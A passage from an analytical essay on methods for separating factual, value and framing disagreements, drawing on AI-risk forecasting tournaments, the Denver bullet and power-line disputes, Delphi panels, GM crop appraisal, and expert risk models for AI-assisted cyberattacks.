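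Each camp cited precedents for its default view. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that people tend to react to danger. The concerned camp pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also doubted that long theoretical arguments are much use for predicting the future, and wanted evidence of real systems behaving dangerously. This fits the table of cruxes, where a theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned camp's estimate to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

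This explanation seems the most informative but is also the least tested. The organisers arrived at it by reading participants' comments, and they don't know whether the difference comes from training, personality, social pressure or knowledge of AI. They suggest checking whether the same people also differ over theoretical arguments in other debates. If not, distrust of theory may result from their views on AI rather than cause them.

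The disagreement is also consistent with Aumann's agreement theorem, which assumes that people start with the same priors. The camps started with different priors, and in two months of discussion they heard many arguments but got little new evidence about what AI will do.

### Which camp has forecast better so far

Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030, but one seems to have an answer. It was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of the problems the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900, one of the Millennium Prize problems, or the Collatz conjecture. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem. A panel makes the formal ruling on the question. The median sceptic had given a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the listed problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant 10%,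 so the sceptics did slightly better.

This result should make almost no difference to the dispute. Participants had already estimated what they would think the risk was if it happened. The median was 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned camp, the same as their final estimates.

There is more evidence from the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war. On AI, both groups had expected too little, and superforecasters had done worse. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they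 had assigned to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three standard tests:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI models also reached gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years before either group's median date.

These results count somewhat against the sceptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters from the tournament. But the tournament's experts were not the same people as the concerned camp, and forecasters who underestimated test scores did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Both camps already expected very capable AI this century but disagreed about what it would do.

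Keeping a running score on the 2023 questions would also be unfair. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if it happens, so early results favour the camp that gave higher probabilities, which on most questions was the concerned camp. A fair comparison has to wait until the deadlines pass, when events that didn't happen can be counted too.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

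Scientists in an adversarial collaboration usually have an advantage over the two AI camps, because they can run an experiment and see the result within months or a few years. Even so, they rarely win each other over. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 scholars from 18 such projects. Twenty-nine replied, from 13 of the projects, and only about a third of these respondents reported a clear shift in beliefs.

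None of the 29 said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough, given the evidence. Wishful thinking probably played a part, because 29 people can't all have been at least as right as their opponents unless most of the results were draws. Some of the results may really have been mixed. One arbiter, a neutral third party who helps to run a collaboration, said the findings tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Scholars who felt they had lost may also have been less likely to reply.

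The survey's findings on whether opponents can work together are more encouraging. Most respondents found the collaboration harder than an ordinary project, but conflicts were rare and usually minor, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again. They recommended choosing open-minded opponents, appointing an arbiter whom both sides trust, and writing down predictions before seeing any data. One arbiter analysed the results without knowing which experimental condition each came from. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, so the findings leave out people who abandoned one. The survey also relied on respondents' memories of what they used to believe.

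Much of the extra work went into agreeing on methods, and AI might make that easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists about how strongly members of minority groups stand out to observers. An AI model can quickly propose many tests and has no professional stake in either theory. The opponents would still have to agree in advance which results would count against them, and a dispute over an AI release is likely to stall at that step.

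Double crux is meant for two people who have no laboratory and only an hour or so, and according to Sabien it has not been formally studied. The one-to-one calls in the 2023 project came close to it, since the two people on each call had to summarise each other's views and look for a crux. But every participant had these calls, so the project can't show whether they worked better than ordinary conversation.

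A controlled test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree about something that depends on a fact due to come out within weeks, then randomly assign half the pairs to double crux and half to free discussion. Each person would privately record what would change their mind. When the fact came out, the researchers could check who had changed their mind, and whether the double crux pairs had predicted their own reactions better than the others.

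## Attempts to separate facts from values in technical disputes

The opponents in the AI risk projects volunteered to look for cruxes. But in most public disputes over technology, people take sides long before anyone tries to sort out their arguments, and some of them don't want the arguments sorted out. A few researchers have tried anyway, in disputes over police ammunition, power lines and genetically modified crops.

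### Bullets for the Denver police

In 1974 the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets because they thought a person hit by one could too often still shoot back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming it flattened on impact and so was more likely to stop the person it hit and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Denver Public Library's *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) documents a proposal to ban them.

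*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened in a dispute over police bullets. Both sides were arguing for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a police bullet should do with what each bullet actually does. As a result, policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments they were poor at.

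Hammond and Adelman divided the work differently. They first learned from the policymakers which qualities of a bullet mattered, and settled on three: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings, giving the three qualities equal weight, and recommended a bullet that was better than the old one on all three. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police put it into use.

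The equal weights may have mattered less than they seem to. Take these invented scores, where higher is better:

| | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding serious injury | Protecting bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Bullet X | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Bullet Y | 7 | 6 | 6 | 19 |

Bullet Y beats the old bullet in every column, so anyone who cares about these three dimensions will prefer it, whatever weights they use. But the choice between X and Y depends on values, because someone who gives stopping effectiveness more than 3.5 times the weight of each other dimension will choose X.

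Weighting all dimensions equally is itself a value judgment, and its effect depends on which dimensions are listed. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so including both came close to counting one consideration twice. In the invented example, if the bystander column is dropped, X wins with stopping effectiveness given only twice the weight of injury. An organiser can therefore skew a result just by listing similar harms under two headings.

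Denver is the best-known success of this approach, but it is one case, and Mumpower had worked with Hammond. The two institutions were able to agree on a bullet, but that doesn't mean the critics dropped their objections. It also helped that there was a bullet better than the old one in every respect. A release committee could look for a similar option before arguing about weights. If a month's delay would let hospitals fix their flaws and cost small firms nothing, Ana and Ben could both accept it without agreeing on how bad the break-ins are.

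Adelman later concluded that policymakers should make the value judgments and technical experts the factual ones. The inductive-risk argument applies here too, because an expert has to decide how bad a wound must be before it counts as serious.

### A referee for the power-line dispute

The sociologist Allan Mazur also thought that a rough separation was enough. His chapter with Marino and Becker, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, began as a 1979 article. In it, he argued that values can stay in a factual statement if all the parties share them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision.

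Mazur was more worried about how experts word their claims. One opponent of supersonic aircraft had proposed testing the claim that a fleet would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". That would be true even if the reduction were a thousandth of a percent, so the claim could hardly be wrong. Mazur didn't think such wording was usually a deliberate trick. Experts under attack, especially those with few resources, tend to state their position in a way that is hard to refute.

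Some scientists at the time wanted to settle factual disputes in a science court, where experts from each side would argue before scientific judges. A referee would first collect the factual claims, find out which ones both sides accepted, and mediate over the wording of the rest. Mazur wanted to know whether a referee could do this without any power to make hostile experts cooperate.

He tried it on a dispute over very high-voltage transmission lines in upstate New York and Minnesota. Opponents feared that the lines' electromagnetic fields were dangerous. They also objected to utilities forcing farmers to sell land, and to the nuclear power plants that might follow. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, were the leading technical critics. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts associated with the view that the fields weren't hazardous, and asked for help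 in listing the disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker produced a list. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
2. Fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any such likely effect is harmless.

Most of the pro-line experts called the list vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that no "biological effect" was possible, and almost any change in the body counts as one. The second claim gave no threshold for "likely". The third required them to prove that no hazard existed.

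Marino and Becker then rewrote the list to predict that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nervous system and heart function, and behaviour. They named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A study that compared the two groups and found no difference could now count against these predictions.

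Two of the pro-line experts found this specific enough to say they disagreed with it. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and asked for the strength of the field, the length of exposure, and a complete list of measures, because otherwise the critics could respond to a negative result by proposing something else to measure. The fourth didn't comment.

Even a complete list would have needed a rule for interpreting the results. The revised version names about 18 measures. If researchers tested each at the usual 5% significance level, and the measures were independent, harmless lines would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one apparent difference. The list also predicted only that people would differ, so a slightly taller population would have confirmed part of it. It no longer included the claim about hazard, so it didn't address how much anyone should worry.

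People make both kinds of claim about AI models. "This model could help attackers" belongs on the critics' first list. "Within six months, at least three hospitals will report break-ins in which attackers used this model" belongs on the second, and a panel could discover that it was false.

Exchanging lists also exposed a misunderstanding. The two sides had had almost no direct contact between 1974 and 1977 and had never compared their positions point by point. Marino and Becker believed that one of the pro-line experts thought weak fields could not have biological effects, and they aimed their first claim partly at that view. When Mazur asked him, the expert denied holding it, so a few letters removed one point of dispute after three years of public argument.

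### Why the pro-line experts wouldn't debate

Mazur had shown that a referee could get testable claims out of hostile experts, but he couldn't get the experts to debate them. The pro-line experts as a group did not want to take part in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". One thought it might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried procedure might "go wrong". One worried that the court would contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity supply.

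Some of these objections are reasonable, since an untested court might well reach a wrong verdict. But Mazur saw a simpler reason to refuse, which is that people have little to gain from a debate more likely to help their opponents than themselves. The pro-line experts could already appeal to official bodies, so a win would have left them roughly where they were, while a draw could have encouraged the protesters. Marino and Becker would have gained just by appearing as equals.

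An expert's refusal to debate is therefore poor evidence of a weak case, since the expert's side may simply benefit from leaving things as they are. A laboratory that can release a model without anyone's permission has much the same incentive to refuse as the pro-line experts did. It would have more reason to take part if it needed approval from a sceptical regulator.

The pro-line experts cooperated up to a point. They were willing to criticise the lists in private letters, which let them attack weak claims without giving the critics a platform. An organiser may be able to use private letters to clear up wording and misunderstandings before asking anyone to appear in public.

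Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that a verdict on the facts would probably not change the participants' positions. He still thought a verdict would be useful, because it could influence members of the public who hadn't taken a side. In a dispute over an AI release, the equivalent group might be board members or officials who have to decide but haven't campaigned for either side.

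This was one exercise with six experts, and two of them, Marino and Becker, helped write the account of it. Mazur says he acted independently of them at the time and that the three decided to publish together afterwards. Their co-authorship casts more doubt on the verdict that the exercise was largely successful than on the lists, which readers can compare for themselves.

### Methods designed to bring out value differences

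Mazur tried to remove values from the factual claims, but other methods keep the values and try to make them visible. Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to draw out the strongest opposing views on a policy, not to reach consensus. Panellists rate the desirability and feasibility of each option, the importance of the issues, and their confidence in the arguments. The coordinator then sends the panellists the ratings and the reasons for them.

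The separate scales offer a first clue to the source of a disagreement. If two panellists both think it feasible to restrict a model to vetted users, but only one thinks it desirable, they may have different values or expect different consequences. For example, one might consider the restriction undesirable because they predict it would leave small firms with unrepaired flaws. The coordinator has to read the panellists' reasons to find out. The policy Delphi procedure doesn't itself settle whether values, uncertainty or framing most affects how people rank options, since that would depend on the dispute.

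Snape, Kirkham and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring areas of consensus and conflict around values underpinning public involvement*, used a modified Delphi to look for conflict as well as agreement over whether patients and other members of the public should help to plan and run health research. They invited 740 people, of whom 318 answered the first round and 231 the second. Before collecting data, they decided that 60% agreement would normally count as clear consensus. A stronger category, "critical consensus", required at least 70% agreement and a majority at the extreme end of the scale. When groups' answers differed by more than ten percentage points, they returned to the question in the second round and showed panellists how each group had answered.

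| Statement | Members of the public | Clinical academics | Non-clinical academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is more ethical when the public is involved at every stage | 94% | 67% | 59% |
| It matters if a group holds views that others consider biased | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Tensions between the public and researchers can be resolved | 85% | 89% | 67% |

More than 70% of the whole panel agreed with the statement about ethics, so it qualified as critical consensus. But the academics were far less convinced than the public, a difference that reporting only the total would have hidden.

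The breakdown doesn't show what kind of disagreement it was. The statement about ethics sounds like a pure value judgment, but some panellists may have been thinking about whether involvement prevents harm to patients. On bias, several people commented that every view is biased to some degree, so those who answered "no" may have meant something different by the word than those who answered "yes". The third statement is a prediction. Snape and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rank options, so their results can't show what would change a ranking. The people who replied were probably already committed to public involvement, so the conflict is likely to be wider outside the panel.

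Multicriteria mapping produces rankings. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) applied it to genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape during the British dispute over GM food. Twelve leading figures from government, universities, industry and campaign groups took part. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes the study as a cooperative exercise between industry and campaigners. Mayer worked for GeneWatch, a group concerned about genetic modification, and Stirling and Mayer's partner in the study was a director at the food company Unilever.

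Each participant compared the same six strategies: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three sets of rules. Participants could add their own strategies, and together they added 18. They also chose their own criteria, 117 in all. Each participant scored every strategy on every criterion twice, once on optimistic assumptions and once on pessimistic ones, and then weighted the criteria. A computer program turned these numbers into a ranking, with a range for each strategy. The researchers then varied the weights to see how much the ranking changed.

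Asking for two scores fits the advice in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, which argues that people who don't deal with uncertainty explicitly end up mixing facts with values. Experts who can give a range don't have to decide whether to err on the side of caution, as they would if they could give only one figure.

The design also lets researchers compare three sources of disagreement. Uncertainty appears in the width of each participant's ranges, values in the weights, and framing in the choice of criteria and how participants measure performance. Stirling and Mayer found that framing explained more of the difference between participants than uncertainty or weights did, though both mattered.

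An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two people both give a GM crop 8 for yield and 6 for low pesticide use, and give organic farming 4 and 9. With equal weights, the GM crop wins 14 to 13. One of them then adds a criterion, the independence of farmers from seed companies, and gives the GM crop 3 and organic farming 7. For that person, organic farming now wins 20 to 17, although the two still agree about yield and pesticides. Swapping their scores for yield and pesticide use, as in the swap test, would not change either person's result.

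But framing may not be a separate source of disagreement, because leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. The person who left out farmers' independence may not care about it, which is a matter of values, or may believe that GM crops don't threaten it, which is a matter of fact. They may also think competition law should deal with it, and only this third reason is clearly about framing.

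The procedure also influenced the result. Stirling and Mayer let people choose their own criteria, so their framings could vary widely. In Denver everyone used the same three dimensions, so the experts' ratings couldn't reveal a disagreement over which dimensions to include. A committee that fixes its criteria in advance will get a tidier analysis, but may hear afterwards that it left out what upset people most. In the GM study, every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that official regulation didn't cover.

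The ranges showed that some positions were less absolute than they sounded. Organic farming did as well as any GM strategy in one industry participant's numbers. One opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some of the alternatives at their worst. But the study relied mainly on individual interviews, with little discussion between people who disagreed. It recorded the views of twelve specialists and didn't test whether any of them would change their minds.

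### Language models and podcast guests

Interviews on this scale take months, and the people whose views matter most may refuse to take part. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) avoided both problems by analysing what people had already said in public. They used language models to examine 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which researchers and executives often talk about AI for two or three hours.

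The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones that the argument needed. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a moral judgment. Two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. Finally, the models paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the "root" of the difference, meaning a conflict between premises that didn't depend on any other conflict.

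On human extinction, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly over whether advanced AI will behave in ways that its designers can't anticipate. On employment, they differed over whether earlier technological changes are a good guide to this one. Truong and colleagues concluded that neither dispute involved significant disagreement about moral values. A revised version from September 2026 added more episodes and a third topic, AI companionship, on which values and definitions mattered more, so the original finding doesn't hold for disputes about AI in general.

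The revised version also gives the number of opposed pairs whose conclusions really conflicted, in the sense that one person couldn't hold both:

| Topic | Opposed pairs | Pairs in conflict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 9,182 | 7,526 | 82% |
| Employment | 2,358 | 869 | 37% |
| Companionship | 1,030 | 265 | 26% |

Most of the optimists and pessimists about employment weren't contradicting each other. One person can believe both that AI will create more jobs than it destroys and that many translators will lose theirs. This may be the study's most useful result for someone chairing a panel, because it suggests checking whether two people disagree before asking why.

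The podcast guests are a weak basis for a conclusion about values, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't a random sample. In the original data, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and about 88% were men. The topic is a bigger problem, because nobody on the podcast needs to argue that extinction would be bad, so conversations turn to whether and how it might happen. The values that matter to a release decision concern how much risk to accept for what benefit, and a guest can discuss extinction at length without mentioning them. Truong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which speakers treated their goals as obviously good and didn't spell them out.

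Pairing people by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about how AI will turn out makes such values even harder to find. Two guests who expected the same risk but disagreed about whether to accept it might never have become a pair. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had a similar limitation, since its questions were mainly about probabilities.

The evidence for the models' coding is mixed. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, a clear improvement on an earlier version. But the students judged only whether the arguments were complete and faithful to the summaries, which the models had also written. They didn't check whether the models had correctly labelled a disagreement as causal or moral, which is the step the main conclusion depends on. Agreement between the models doesn't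 show that the labels are correct, since the models may share a bias. In an earlier study by Koçak and colleagues, language models identified the sources of conflicts in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but they attributed too many of them to causal beliefs, an error that would also produce this study's result.

One of the published examples shows how uncertain the labels can be. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are manageable because AI will improve gradually and engineers will add safeguards along the way, as they did with jet engines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. The models identified three independent roots: a forecast about whether AI will develop gradually, a causal question about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and a factual question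 about whether people will keep finding countermeasures as they have in the past. But the last two rest on Yampolskiy's premise that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so a human coder might have counted them as one root and given it either label.

The same example may contain a value disagreement that doesn't appear in the models' output. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concluded, in part, that nobody can guarantee safety forever. An engineer could accept both statements about jet engines and still fly. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the chance of losing control, they might still disagree about whether anything short of a guarantee is good enough. An interviewer could find out by asking each for the highest risk he would accept.

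## Expert panels that estimated risks from AI

LeCun and Yampolskiy may differ in how much risk they would accept, but recent expert panels on AI have mostly asked only how likely various harms are. The panels usually report averages or medians, which don't explain why members disagreed. Finding the reasons requires looking at how the organisers defined each harm, whether they split it into steps, and what individual members wrote.

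### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Between September and November 2025, a team based mainly at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. They reported the results the following June in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people from its own database and panellists' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Panellists also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and they may be especially worried about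 those. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel included very few people from the developers' side of a typical release dispute.

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the panellists' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe for four of the risks.

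| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and that all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with mitigations. The team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations short, so two panellists with different estimates may have been imagining different policies.

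### The disagreement behind the averages

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around the average for weapons and cyberattacks. This interval measures uncertainty in the average, but it can also be used to estimate how widely the experts' answers varied. Its width implies a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of people who answered gives the standard deviation of their answers, which is about 29 points if all 84 panellists with expertise in this risk answered.

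Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if three-quarters of the panellists said 5% and the rest said 69%, the average would be 21%, with a standard deviation of about 28 points, though nobody would have answered close to 21%. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

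The team's other summary figure, expected severity, leaves out even more. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, it is the average of the levels of harm, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. An expert who is certain of substantial harm (level 3) therefore gets the same score as one who sees an even chance of negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophe (level 5). On the scale for physical harm, the first expects between 1 and 99 casualties, while the second sees a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. The five risks with the highest expected severity all score between 3.44 and 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%.

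### What counts as a catastrophe

The panel's scale counts more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy as catastrophic. Equating the first two thresholds values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead. Panellists who followed the scale applied these equivalences whether or not they agreed with them. Those who adjusted their answers to their own view of what is catastrophic included a value judgment in what looks like a forecast.

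The panellists' comments, which the team published in a supplement, show that they also disagreed over what to count. One argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost far more than $20 billion a year, or over $100 billion in five years. Anyone who reasons this way should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while someone who pictures a million deaths might say 2%. Some of the very high answers implied by the interval could therefore have come from panellists who were counting losses that had already begun.

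Another panellist calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers on $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society was much better off overall. A third asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or compare it with a world without AI. Release committees face the same question when they choose a baseline for marginal risk. Two members can agree on everything that will happen after a release and still report different risks, because only one of them subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway.

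The question about AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, did not work. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems. Some panellists considered whether AI systems could suffer, while others considered the harm people might do if they wrongly believed that AI systems could. The team left these ratings out of its main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

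In a separate question, panellists chose the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. Only 26.8% chose the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in severity. This gap may reflect panellists' values, if they care about harms to human independence that the scale doesn't capture well. But the two rankings come from different groups, because everyone could choose any risk on this question, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

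### Dropout, movement and consensus

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues report the panel's final answers but not how much the answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the feedback brought the experts closer to agreement.

Between rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. The team also pre-filled each person's earlier answers. This saved the panellists work and may have reduced the pressure to conform, but it makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret. The panellist may have considered the other side's arguments and rejected them, or may just have clicked through without reconsidering.

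In one published comment, a panellist explained raising their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from minimal to high, citing the spread of AI tutoring and grading and the sensitivity of student records. That sounds more like learning than conformity. Another panellist held that every kind of organisation is highly vulnerable to false information, regardless of the consensus. The team selected the published comments partly for their clarity, so we can't tell from them how common either reaction was.

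The panel also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, and how responsible they are for addressing it, on scales from 1 to 5. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, though a supplement gives the latter threshold as 50%. By the team's count, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

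Part of that difference comes from the rule itself. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the rating meets or nearly meets the second condition. In the middle of the scale, 45% of panellists might answer 3, with 25% each answering 2 and 4. Then 95% are within one point of the median, but the rating does not count as consensus because too few panellists chose the median itself. A committee that used this rule might spend its time on moderate ratings that were no more divided than the extreme ones.

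### Facts, values and words in the comments

Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement over vulnerability as largely empirical and disagreement over responsibility as largely normative, or about values. More evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. But whether a cloud company, for example, should be held responsible for harm caused by its customers' AI systems depends on how much weight one gives to indirect causes.

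This is a reasonable first guess, but the division isn't that clean, because the panel's question about responsibility combined an organisation's obligation to act, its capability to act and its causal influence on the harm. The last two are largely factual, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the three separately.

The comments on responsibility include all three kinds of disagreement. One panellist thought the others overestimated developers' technical ability to stop general-purpose AI from polluting public information, which is an empirical claim. Another argued that companies that adopt chatbots, rather than those that make them, should look after displaced call-centre workers, which is a value judgment. A third rated regulators as minimally responsible for fraud because their job is to hold others responsible, much as judges aren't responsible for crimes.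 Someone who rated regulators as highly responsible could agree with that reasoning, so this difference may be purely definitional.

The ratings of vulnerability weren't purely factual either. One panellist said that users suffer harm from attacks on AI systems but aren't "exposed" to them, because attackers target developers and the companies that deploy the systems. The panel's definition of vulnerability included both exposure and harm, so panellists who agreed about who gets attacked and who suffers could still give different ratings.

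The study's organisers also move from forecasts to recommendations in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public. They write that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that experts "point to" stronger controls and enforceable rules. But the survey didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A reader could accept every estimate and still reject the recommendations because they doubt the controls would help or are more willing to accept risk.

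### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

The Delphi team asked for one distribution covering everything from lone hackers to national weapons programmes. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published much more detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For one model, nine experts each made 50 estimates using the IDEA protocol.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general approach. They start with a specific kind of attacker, target and attack, and multiply four quantities:

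annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the chance of success to 3%, the annual damage rises to $54 million. The damage nearly triples, although none of the three factors rises by more than 50%.

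The experts link these quantities to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. For example, they might look at a programming task and estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if that task is the hardest its AI can solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, its benchmark score then gives an estimate of the risk without another panel.

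The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of several steps, which makes it possible to see where experts disagree. In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that an attempt to extort money from a hospital will succeed:

| | Breaking in | Spreading undetected | Getting paid | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Dan | 80% | 5% | 25% | 1% |
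| Erik | 25% | 50% | 80% | 10% |

Carla's total is ten times Dan's, entirely because their estimates for spreading undetected differ. A trial in which testers use the model inside a copy of a hospital's network might settle this. Carla and Erik have the same total, so they would appear to agree in an ordinary survey. But Carla thinks attackers usually get in and then fail to get paid, while Erik thinks they usually fail to get in but get paid if they do, so the two may recommend different safeguards.

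Murray and colleagues suggest using the estimates to find the most influential disagreement. They expect it to be about quantities, such as the number of attackers, more often than probabilities, because quantities have no upper limit. For example, two experts who put the chance of success at 20% and 60% differ by a factor of three, while estimates of 100 and 10,000 attackers differ by a factor of 100.

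Their method of combining answers also preserves some of the disagreement. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's estimates. The results for Carla and Dan would therefore form two clusters, around 10% and 1%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first would give a single figure of about 5.5%, which neither expert believes.

Smaller steps may also make mistakes easier to notice. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but only one person took part.

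### The case for estimating the outcome directly

An expert might estimate the whole attack better than its parts. Somebody who has investigated hundreds of break-ins may know roughly how often attackers get into hospitals without being able to list all the ways they do it. Murray and colleagues accept that a detailed model will miss some routes that an expert would have allowed for intuitively. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate each step, so that the combined figure does not describe any attack that could happen.

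Small errors can also accumulate. If an expert underestimates the probability of each of five steps by 20%, the estimate for the whole attack is only about a third of what it should be. Leaving out a route also lowers the estimate. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give an attacker a 19% chance of success, and a third raises this to 27%. The models do not account for routes that nobody has thought of. This resembles the dispute between the two styles of reasoning that Teshi described in the 2023 project, because listing everything an attacker must get right tends to produce a low estimate.

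Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting a step only until an expert can reasonably estimate it, and they avoid splitting a step if there is good data on its overall outcome. A panel could also ask experts to estimate the overall risk directly before showing them the steps. If Dan's direct estimate is 8% but his estimates for the steps multiply to 1%, either the model has left something out or Dan hasn't thought the attack through. The panel would benefit from finding out which before comparing his answer with Carla's.

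A release decision also needs a different baseline. Murray and colleagues compare attacks that use AI with attacks that use little or none, but a committee considering whether to release open weights needs to know how much risk the model adds beyond the open models already available. It could roughly calculate this from the same estimates by subtracting the risk at the best existing open model's benchmark score from the risk at the new model's score. This works only while the benchmark still has tasks that the new model can't solve.

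The models measure harm in dollars, so they avoid the conversions between deaths, money and democracy that the Delphi study used. But a dollar measure leaves out a patient's death caused by a hospital's computers being down, unless somebody puts a price on that death. The experts can therefore agree on the damage while the committee still disagrees about whether dollars are the right measure.

### Biological risk under different safeguards

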